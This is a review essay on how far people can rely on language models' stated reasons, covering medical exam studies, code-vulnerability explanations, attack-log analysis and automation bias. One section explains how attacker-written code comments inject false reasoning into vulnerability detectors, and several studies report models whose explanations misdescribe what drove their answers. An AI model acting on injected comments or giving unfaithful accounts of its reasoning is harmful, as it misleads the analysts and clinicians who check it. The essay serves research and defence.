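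Exam writers also tend to supply several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so a model can often still reach it when one is removed. The 10% figure therefore does not show that the other 90% of the steps were invented. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps mattered.

The researchers put more weight on another comparison. Removing a clue that ChatGPT had cited made a correct answer wrong 5% of the time, but made a wrong answer right 31% of the time. If removing a cited clue helps more often than it hurts, the clue probably did not have the role described in the explanation. But the 31% comes from only 8 questions, and the corresponding figures for Gemini and Claude come from 11 and 14. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant only for ChatGPT.

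Chance could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 20. On average, it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. If the researchers ask the same questions again without removing anything, on average 5 of the 10 wrong answers become right, a "rescue" rate of 50%, and 5 of the 90 right answers become wrong, a "damage" rate of about 6%. The study used the models' default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs, and did not rerun the unedited questions for comparison.

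The paper is also inconsistent about how much accuracy Claude lost. The text gives 1 percentage point, but the results table shows a fall from 86% to 78%. The larger figure would suggest that the redacted phrases mattered more than the text implies.

### When 23% of the reasons count

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed each concept $c$ from the question $q$ and checked whether the answer $A$ changed. Their score is the fraction of the cited concepts $C$ whose removal changed it:

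$$\mathrm{CFS} = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

Across all models, the score was 23.3%. It was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, a difference Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

One example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding great vessel. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and had an alcohol use disorder. When asked what further tests would probably find, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of the genetic condition DiGeorge syndrome.

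| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five concepts count as causal, so the score is 0.60. But the case as printed does not name DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism; the model inferred both from the findings. If the researchers had nothing to delete, the model received the same question twice and changed its answer by chance. Hypoparathyroidism means a low level of parathyroid hormone, so they may instead have deleted that answer option, which the model had chosen. The model would then have had to choose a different option, whatever its reasons for the first choice. Without these two concepts, only one of the remaining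 three would count as causal, and the score would be 0.33.

The model's answer to this case also depended on the wording. The researchers had the case reworded three times with the clinical content unchanged, and one rewording led GPT-4o-mini to choose a different genetic condition.

Such instability can inflate the score, because some answers will change by chance. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times, so we can roughly estimate this effect from their figures. If a model gives its usual answer with frequency $c$, a new run will differ from that answer with probability $1 - c$. Two single runs will differ with probability $2c(1-c)$ if the model's other answers are all the same. These formulas give the lower and upper figures in the table, respectively.

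| Model | Frequency of usual answer | Changes expected with nothing removed | Changes after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 8–15% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 17–28% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 92% | 8–15% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 9–16% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 4–8% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 27–39% | 28% |

The estimate assumes that every question is equally stable and that both experiments used the same sampling settings. Under these assumptions, chance could explain the entire scores of MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, and perhaps that of GLM. It could not fully explain the scores of the other three models, so their answers did depend on some of the concepts they cited. Chance raises the score, but redundant clues lower it, so the share of reasons that mattered could be higher or lower than 23.3%.

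Instability could also explain the correctness paradox more simply. Models tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where their answers vary more. Bolla and colleagues found that less consistent answers had higher scores (the correlation between consistency and the score was −0.47). Easy questions may also contain more redundant clues. Either mechanism could produce the gap between right and wrong answers even if the explanations were equally faithful.

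They also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Two runs of the same model on the same question shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts on average, so much of the difference between models may come from how they phrase the concepts or which five they happen to list, rather than from different reasons for their answers.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, though Bolla and colleagues describe it as the closest to their own. It used a second language model to write realistic counterfactuals and a Bayesian hierarchical model to estimate how much each concept affected the answers. A counterfactual can replace a finding with a plausible alternative, whereas deleting the finding leaves a gap in the text. The Bayesian model can also combine evidence from many questions, so a chance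 change in one answer affects the estimate less. But the result depends on whether the second language model changed only the intended concept.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the models' written reasoning as well as the question. They tested 14 models, mostly small open ones, and collected about 364,000 responses. When they cut a chain of thought in half, deleted a step or replaced a key term, average accuracy barely moved, staying within 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Nine open models also did about as well when they answered without written reasoning.

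The question remained in the prompt throughout, so a model could ignore the damaged reasoning and solve the question again. Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right. Still, two different tests both suggest that these models could usually reach their answers without the content of the reasoning a doctor would have read.

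The result was less certain when Xu and colleagues changed details in the question, such as the patient's age, a negation or the severity of the illness. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", for example, Llama-3.1-8B kept discussing the acute form and gave the same drug. Across the 11 open models, the chain of thought did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

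Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually acceptable. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed on 98.5% of them that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. An explanation also doesn't need to mention a patient's new age if it makes no difference. The mountain sickness case is worse than an omission, because the model described an illness that was no longer in the question.

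The more dangerous cases were among the answers that did change. The two doctors examined 75 of these answers, and both judged 10 of them clinically harmful. In one, a model reclassified a patient with signs resembling sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) as non-urgent after the patient's demographic details were changed.

Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that they did not drive the answer. They would call a chain unfaithful only if it also misdescribed what drove the answer. A decorative chain could still help a doctor check an answer, just as the reasons in a textbook can help without having produced the answer.

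Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now right. A model that had worked out the correct treatment should select the new option, because that treatment is no longer listed. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, GPT-4o's from 85% to 49% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%.

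Bedi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied on familiar question-and-answer patterns. But the new questions are also harder in another way, because the model must reject every remaining option when it may be used to choosing the best one. No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how far their scores would have dropped. The result casts doubt on explanations that present a step-by-step diagnosis, but because the researchers scored only the answers, it does not show what any particular explanation left out.

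### Reasons that describe a scan

When a model explains its reading of a scan, it may mention a shadow in the lung or an enlarged heart. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether models needed the image to answer. They gave four related models 400 medical questions with the real image, a blank one, a scrambled one or none.

The basic model answered 56.5% of questions correctly with the real image and 34.5% without it, so it used the image. A version with further training on medical images scored 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without. The extra training had mostly taught it to answer from the wording of the question. If this version justified an answer by pointing to a shadow in the image, the shadow may not have been the reason for the answer, since the model was almost as accurate without the image.

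In a larger comparison that included these models, the researchers replaced each image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. A model that starts with a low score has less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of this difference.

Zafar and colleagues then trained a model to change its answer when the image changed. Its accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the basic model's, but it gave the same answer to the real and scrambled images 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the basic model. By this measure, it did not rely more on the image than the basic model did.

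Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, studied the next step, from the written reasoning to the answer. They changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning about a scan and checked whether the answer changed to match. In one version, they presented the edited text to the model as evidence. In the other, they inserted it as if the model had just written it and let the model continue.

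The model LLaVA-Med followed the edit in 33.3% of cases with the first method and 73.5% with the second. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. LLaVA-Med could look largely unfaithful or largely faithful depending on how the researchers delivered the edit. Unlike Afolabi and Bolla's tests on exam questions, this test controlled for irrelevant changes. Rewording the reasoning without altering a clinical fact changed at most 3.3% of the answers.

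These high figures need careful reading because LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is only that it appears enlarged, editing the reasoning amounts to editing the answer. The test also cannot show whether the model got the original statement from the scan. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the scan with a grey rectangle, both models followed the edited text slightly to moderately more often.

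The models responded least to edits that swapped left and right. Even with the second method, LLaVA-Med followed only 17% of these edits and MedGemma 47%, compared with 86% and 74% when the edit added or removed a finding. The left-right results come from only 29 and 38 cases, but they matter because a surgeon who relies on the side named in an explanation could operate on the wrong one.

Bhowal and colleagues also describe a chest X-ray study in which Moll and colleagues gave models false cues, such as an invented radiologist's opinion. Text cues altered the explanations more than image cues did, and accuracy did not reliably indicate the quality of an explanation.

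### From exam questions to patients

In one experiment, Afolabi and colleagues used 30 posts from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice, rather than exam questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' replies on scales from 1 to 5. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople's trust scores were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83.

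Laypeople tended to trust Gemini's replies more when physicians rated them as more accurate, but ChatGPT's replies showed almost no such relationship. The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated as more accurate were also harder for laypeople to understand. The sample was small, and the raters in each group agreed only moderately. The paper describes the physicians as assessing faithfulness, but they saw only the finished replies, so they could judge only whether the advice was sound and complete.

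Nobody has yet run a comparable faithfulness test on the records that doctors use. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) found only one clinical study that removed reasoning steps to test their effect, by Afolabi and colleagues, and none that did so with free-text answers about a patient's record over time. The tests by Bolla and Xu, which the review does not cover, also used exam-style questions.

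Results on exam questions may not carry over to real cases. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Alaa and colleagues in which a leading model's correct answers to exam questions only weakly predicted correct answers on real cases. The ranking of models could even reverse between the two. If accuracy transfers this poorly, a faithfulness score from the same exam questions is no more reliable a guide to real cases than an accuracy score.

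A record also differs from an exam question in ways that affect the tests. Suppose the pneumonia patient's penicillin allergy appears in six old notes, but a recent letter from an allergy clinic says that she tolerates amoxicillin. Deleting one note would change nothing because the other five still record the allergy, and deleting all six would alter her medical history. A model that rejects amoxicillin because of the allergy might report its reason faithfully and still be wrong, because the letter supersedes the notes. Jiang and colleagues found no benchmark that directly tests whether models recognise when a later entry replaces an earlier one.

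Doctors often record how sure they are of a diagnosis. In a study by Du and colleagues that the review describes, models preserved that level of uncertainty in fewer than half of cases. An explanation could therefore cite a real entry that influenced the answer, but present a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" as a firm diagnosis.

Free-text answers are also harder to compare. With a multiple-choice question, the researcher checks whether the letter has changed, but if a treatment plan changes after a deletion, someone must decide whether the new dose, wording or order of tests matters clinically. The most serious fault may be an omission from both versions. Jiang and colleagues describe a test by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria for a good response, but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. If a plan leaves out an urgent referral, the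 model will usually give no reason for the omission, so a faithfulness test has nothing to remove.

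## How far can a security analyst rely on a model's reasons?

Security teams use language models mainly to inspect source code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, and to help analysts in a security operations centre make sense of alerts and attacks. In both jobs, an analyst with enough time can check the model's stated reason against the code or the log.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides a centre's work into detection, analysis and response. Software raises the alerts, junior analysts sort them, and more experienced colleagues investigate the serious ones. A model's explanation matters most during analysis, when someone must decide whether an alert is real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a field study in which 45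 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over 10 months. They most often asked for help with understanding, analysing or writing commands, which accounted for 31% of the queries.

Banstola and colleagues report that the analysts in that study made the decisions themselves. They also describe a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which a model's unaided summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. The practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* attributed such limitations less to the models than to unprepared centres and people who rely on the tools too readily, but tests of the models' explanations suggest that the models also cause a good share of them.

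### A right verdict for the wrong reason

The C function below removes an entry from a program's temporary store. It is simplified from an example in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026).

```c
void evict(cache_t *cache, int key) {
    entry_t *e = find(cache, key);
    if (e == NULL) return;
    drop_from_index(cache, key);   /* removes the entry */
    e->refs = e->refs - 1;
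    if (e->refs == 0) {
        free(e);
        write_log(e->name);
    }
}
```

The call `free(e)` gives the entry's memory back, so the program may reuse it for something else. The next line reads the entry's name from that memory. This is a use-after-free, a flaw that can crash a program or expose its data. Writing the log before freeing the entry fixes it.

Suppose that `drop_from_index` only removes the key from an index, and that the comment beside it is out of date. A model that relies on the comment might report a use-after-free because `drop_from_index` frees the entry and the next line uses it. The verdict is correct, including the type of flaw. But a developer who trusts the reason would move `drop_from_index` to the end of the function, leave the faulty log line alone and close the ticket, even though attackers could still exploit the flaw.

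*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real software in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text. The actual flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text and in this case read past the end of the data. The model had described that call as good practice.

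### How often is the reason wrong?

Lu and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct verdict through wrong reasoning, using 114 published vulnerabilities whose causes people had verified. Each came in a vulnerable and a patched version, which gave 228 pieces of code. Ten models judged twice whether each piece was vulnerable, once knowing which type of flaw to look for and once without knowing. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with the verified one. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. The share was 26.1% when models were told the type of flaw and 34.6% when they were not.

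The researchers also read 400 of the explanations themselves. They disagreed with GPT-5 on 9% of those it had marked as wrong and 1.5% of those it had marked as right. If those error rates hold for the correct verdicts, the true figure is about 29%, so errors in GPT-5's marking are not the main source of uncertainty.

The models' accuracy matters more. They were right in 2,394 of 4,560 judgements, or 52.5%, when guessing would have given about 50%. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, and a lucky guess will rarely come with the right cause. A more accurate model might therefore give wrong reasons for a much smaller share of its correct verdicts.

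Lu and colleagues identified 12 types of failure in the 400 explanations. Some explanations focused on the wrong part of the code or included variables that did not exist. More often, they were wrong about what the code did or contained faulty reasoning about it, for example by citing evidence for a flaw but leaving out a safety check that ruled it out. Telling a model to stick to the code would not prevent these more common mistakes, because every line it cites may be real.

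Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, reported far more favourable results. A practitioner graded explanations from four models for 251 vulnerable functions, giving up to 2 points each for correctness and completeness. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.942 across the two scales and received full marks on both for 93.6% of its explanations. The other three models averaged between 1.84 and 1.88.

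| | Lu and colleagues | Lira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Vulnerable and patched versions, with related functions | Vulnerable functions only, each shown alone |
| Correct verdicts | 52.5% across ten models | 98% for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Grader | GPT-5, checked against experts on 400 explanations | One practitioner |
| Reference | Verified cause, drawn from the fix, bug reports and developers' discussions | Public record of the type of flaw, affected lines and patch |
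| Result | Wrong reason behind 30.3% of correct verdicts | Mean of 1.942 out of 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The choice of code probably explains much of the difference. Every function that Lira and colleagues used was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have been right every time. No model had to explain why a patched function was safe, and none could raise a false alarm.

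Lira and colleagues' sample also seems to have left out most of the failures. GPT-4.1 Mini called 24% of the vulnerable functions safe, but only 7% of its graded explanations scored zero for correctness. They acknowledge that the grades depended on one person's judgement and that the models may have seen the published flaws during training. Lu and colleagues also used published flaws, so memory could have helped the models in both studies.

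A recent model can therefore often describe a flaw well when one exists. Analysts seldom know in advance whether code is flawed, so the test with patched code is closer to their work. Newer models still do poorly on such tests. Hu and colleagues had two experts read the explanations that four models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, and the models named the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of cases. Between 19% and 34% of their responses relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that nobody could verify from the code shown.

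### Explaining an attack from the logs

An analyst investigating an attack reads logs, which record events such as programs starting and files being opened. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditBench, a test built from 51 scenarios, some harmless and some with simulated attacks. Five models had to decide whether an alert indicated a real attack, or find signs that an attacker had moved to another machine, arranged to keep access or taken data.

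When a model correctly found an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the model's explanation from 1 to 5 against a description of what had happened. The average scores were 3.79 for sorting alerts, 4.64 for movement between machines, 4.42 for continued access and 4.23 for stolen data. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models tested, but on a sample of 30 explanations, 93% of its scores were within one point of the researchers' scores, and its scores were slightly lower on average.

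These scores leave out every attack that a model missed. GPT-5's explanations of movement between machines averaged a perfect 5, but that average covers only the 2 instances, out of 24, that the model found when it read the logs in a compact form.

The scores also exclude explanations of false alarms, even though false alarms were common. In one set of harmless log excerpts, the two Gemini 2.5 models reported an attack in about 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 8%. An analyst who cannot yet tell real attacks from false alarms has to read the explanations of both.

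Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared. In 18 of them, the explanations relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or tasks. One harmless scheduled task was called `clear_logs`, and both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the name as strong evidence that someone was covering their tracks. The task did have that name, so an analyst who only checked the quoted details against the log would have found nothing wrong.

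### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

All these scores measure soundness or agreement with the known facts, not faithfulness. A developer fixing one bug usually needs only soundness, because a correct description of the flaw leads to the right patch however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more to a team deciding which code it can trust the model to review. A model that recognises famous bugs by their function names could explain them correctly but miss the same mistake in new code.

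Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions can partly test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, because the patch removes the flaw and leaves most of the code unchanged. If a model classifies a function as vulnerable because of a particular flaw, removing that flaw should normally change the verdict. In the expert audit by Hu and colleagues, the four models classified both versions as vulnerable in 33% to 58% of pairs. In those pairs, the verdict did not depend on the flaw that the patch removed. The stated reason may have been something else in both versions, so a complete test would also compare the reasons given for each verdict.

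Researchers can also test what a model depends on by changing details that should not matter. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs and changed features such as variable names without altering what the programs did. They scored the models from 0 to 100, counting a flaw as found only if the model also gave the right cause. In tests that did not specify which type of flaw to look for, the changes lowered the average score from 53 to 27. A drop this large suggests that names and layout influenced the models' verdicts, even if a model explains its verdict entirely in terms of what the code does.

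Looking inside a model does not easily show whether an analyst can rely on its stated reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations contained its stated reasoning about 200 pieces of code. They trained probes to detect whether the reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw or following data through the program. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

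This shows that researchers can recover the content of the reasoning from the activations, but not that the reasoning caused the answer. The researchers recorded the activations while the model was rereading its finished reasoning, so the probes may have detected what it had just read. Simple classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes' advantage over these classifiers was also no larger on the model's own reasoning than on another model's.

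### When an attacker writes part of the prompt

The misleading notes in the medical tests represented honest mistakes, but in cybersecurity an adversary can write text to deceive the model. Attackers choose the names of their files and can submit code with comments to a shared project. The model receives this text in the same prompt as the analyst's question. In *ALIBI* (2026), comments written by an attacker made four vulnerability detectors miss flaws in more than 90% of attempts.

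Such a comment can give the model both a wrong verdict and a reason for it. If the comment says that an earlier function has already checked the input, the model can repeat this in its explanation as though it had verified it. The analyst then reads what looks like an independent review but is partly the attacker's argument. A second model may not help, because it reads the same comment. In Hu and colleagues' original version of the `evict` example, the outdated comment misled both the model that inspected the code and the one that judged its explanation, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

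A faithful explanation has a practical use here that it doesn't have for a single accidental bug. If the explanation includes the comment that led the model to call the code safe, the analyst knows to check that comment. In the medical tests, GPT-5.4 usually failed to mention bare assertions that had changed its answer. If it treats comments in code the same way, analysts will often miss the comment they most need to check.

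A reviewer can check whether comments affected the verdict by removing them and running the model again. A changed verdict is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack, because honest comments also contain useful information. Reviewers can test file names in the same way. The false alarms in AuditBench suggest that an attacker might avoid detection by choosing dull names, although Anand and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the models.

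### Tying each claim to evidence

Some researchers now make models write their reasons in a form that software can check. Lu and colleagues' method, DAGVUL, trains small models to write their analysis as a graph. The graph starts from facts in the code, and the model must link each later step to the earlier steps it depends on. Training rewards the model when the steps connect to a conclusion and the conclusion matches the known cause.

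They report the results as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of real flaws found. A flaw counts as found only if the stated cause is also right. For one model with 8 billion parameters, DAGVUL achieved

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.917 \times 0.579}{0.917 + 0.579} \approx 0.71$$

Before this training, the same model scored 0.66 with an ordinary chain of thought. Its precision rose from 57% to 92%, but its recall fell from 77% to 58%, so analysts would waste less time on false alarms but miss more real flaws. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex scored 0.78 and 0.81 by looking up other files in the project. They run on much larger models, so the comparison can't show how much the extra files helped, but it suggests that structure is not the only way to get sounder reasons.

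VERA, which Hu and colleagues built, can check explanations even when the true cause is unknown. The model fills in a record of the relevant variables, each change in their state, the type of flaw and the verdict. Eight checks then compare the record with the code and look for contradictions within the record. Five use fixed rules, two use a language model and one uses both. For the `evict` function, the model would record that `drop_from_index` frees the entry. A rule would flag this claim because nothing in the code shown supports it.

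To test the checks, the researchers planted errors in the records. Three checks each caught every planted error of the kind it was meant to find, including verdicts that contradicted the rest of the record. The check for unsupported assumptions was much less dependable, catching 20% to 47% of these planted errors with GPT-4.1 as the judge but at least 90% with a model from Mistral.

In 87% of the records where VERA's rules found an error, a language-model judge reading the model's free-form explanation reported none. Hu and colleagues report this as VERA exposing 87% of the reasoning errors that an ordinary judge misses, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. No human checked whether VERA or the judge was right, and some of the errors VERA found may come from the model filling in the form badly rather than from a faulty analysis.

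An analyst also cannot use VERA to decide which verdicts to believe, because each type of error was about equally common in records with correct and incorrect verdicts. In one comparison, the rules flagged at least 91% of all records. VERA can still identify the step that needs checking. Its checks provide far weaker assurance than a machine-checked proof about the software itself, and a record that passes them all could still misdescribe how the model reached its verdict.

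For reports on attacks, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, limit the language model to a smaller role. Other software detects the attack, estimates how far it has progressed and chooses a response, such as disconnecting a computer. The language model only turns this evidence into a report. A program then splits the report into separate claims and calculates

$$F = \frac{\text{number of claims that match the evidence}}{\text{number of claims in the report}}$$

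If $F$ is below 0.8, the model has to write the report again. The average $F$ was 0.68 for the same model without these measures and 0.92 with them. Some of that rise came from rejecting low-scoring reports, but the average was still 0.86 without the rejection step.

Phan and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether the report agrees with the evidence supplied, not whether it describes the computation behind the decision. It also counts only the claims the report makes, so leaving out an important event does not lower it. In their worked example, a report with a score of 0.83 passes, although about one claim in six has no support. The evidence comes from detection software, which can be wrong. If that software mistakes an administrator's routine work for an intrusion, a report that accurately repeats the mistake will get the maximum score of 1.

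## Do explanations help the people who must check the model?

A person usually makes the last check on a model's answer, whether the model is recommending an antibiotic or classifying an alert. That check can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without verifying it enough, even when other information contradicts it. Aviation researchers were the first to describe this bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Parasuraman and Manzey traced the problem to limited attention in a 2010 analysis of aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People with a heavy mental load were especially likely to skip their own check. The bias also grows as advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under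 Falsified Findings* (2026).

The effect can be very large. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

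A real product should be wrong less often than that simulated one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI tool was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted the tool's error to the patient's detriment in 12 cases, which is only about 0.2% of all readings but one in ten of the tool's errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) adds that high accuracy can make the person checking more likely to miss the errors that remain.

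### More trust or better trust

Explanations could reduce automation bias by giving people something to check, or increase it by making the advice more convincing. Trust ratings cannot show which happens. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, for example, laypeople trusted three models almost equally, although physicians rated the models' accuracy differently. Studies should instead test whether people who see the explanation accept right advice and reject wrong advice more often than people who see only the answer.

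A rise in overall accuracy can hide the fact that people are catching fewer of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 90 right and 10 wrong recommendations. Doctors who see only the recommendations accept 72 of the right ones and reject 6 of the wrong ones, so they judge 78 correctly. Doctors who also see explanations accept 81 of the right ones but reject only 3 of the wrong ones. They judge 84 correctly, but 7 wrong recommendations reach patients instead of 4.

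Some experiments report only overall results. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The researchers did not separate cases where the model's advice was right from cases where it was wrong, so the results do not show whether the volunteers caught more of the model's errors.

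### Wrong advice from a machine

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions from language models, reports that the biased advice made the clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when a language model explained it, although the explanations contained a significant number of errors.

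Doctors who have learned about these weaknesses still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases.

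Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it. The trial also did not compare advice with and without reasons.

### Radiologists and a chain of thought

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct comparison, a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others received output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

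Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis without the reasoning. The 7.2-point difference measures the effect of the explanation itself, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Some of that gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When its diagnosis was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. In a regression that controlled for whether the diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists still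 did better with the step-by-step reasoning.

The reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed 30% of the wrong ones when they saw the reasoning, compared with 25% to 31% when they saw the diagnosis alone. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors and 90.8% if it did not. Unless those errors were trivial, many radiologists were probably not checking the reasoning closely, which weakens Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning worked because radiologists could check it.

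The list of five diagnoses did worse. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options can seem complete, so readers stop looking for anything else. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so some of the wrong diagnoses on the lists may simply have been harder to reject.

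### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each eight problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. About 25 people saw each format.

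| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the chain of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They also say that only the two-sided explanation improved both rates, but the summary did too. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance.

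The experiment also shows that readers' sense of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the chain of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument and had played no part in producing the answer.

### Sources instead of reasons

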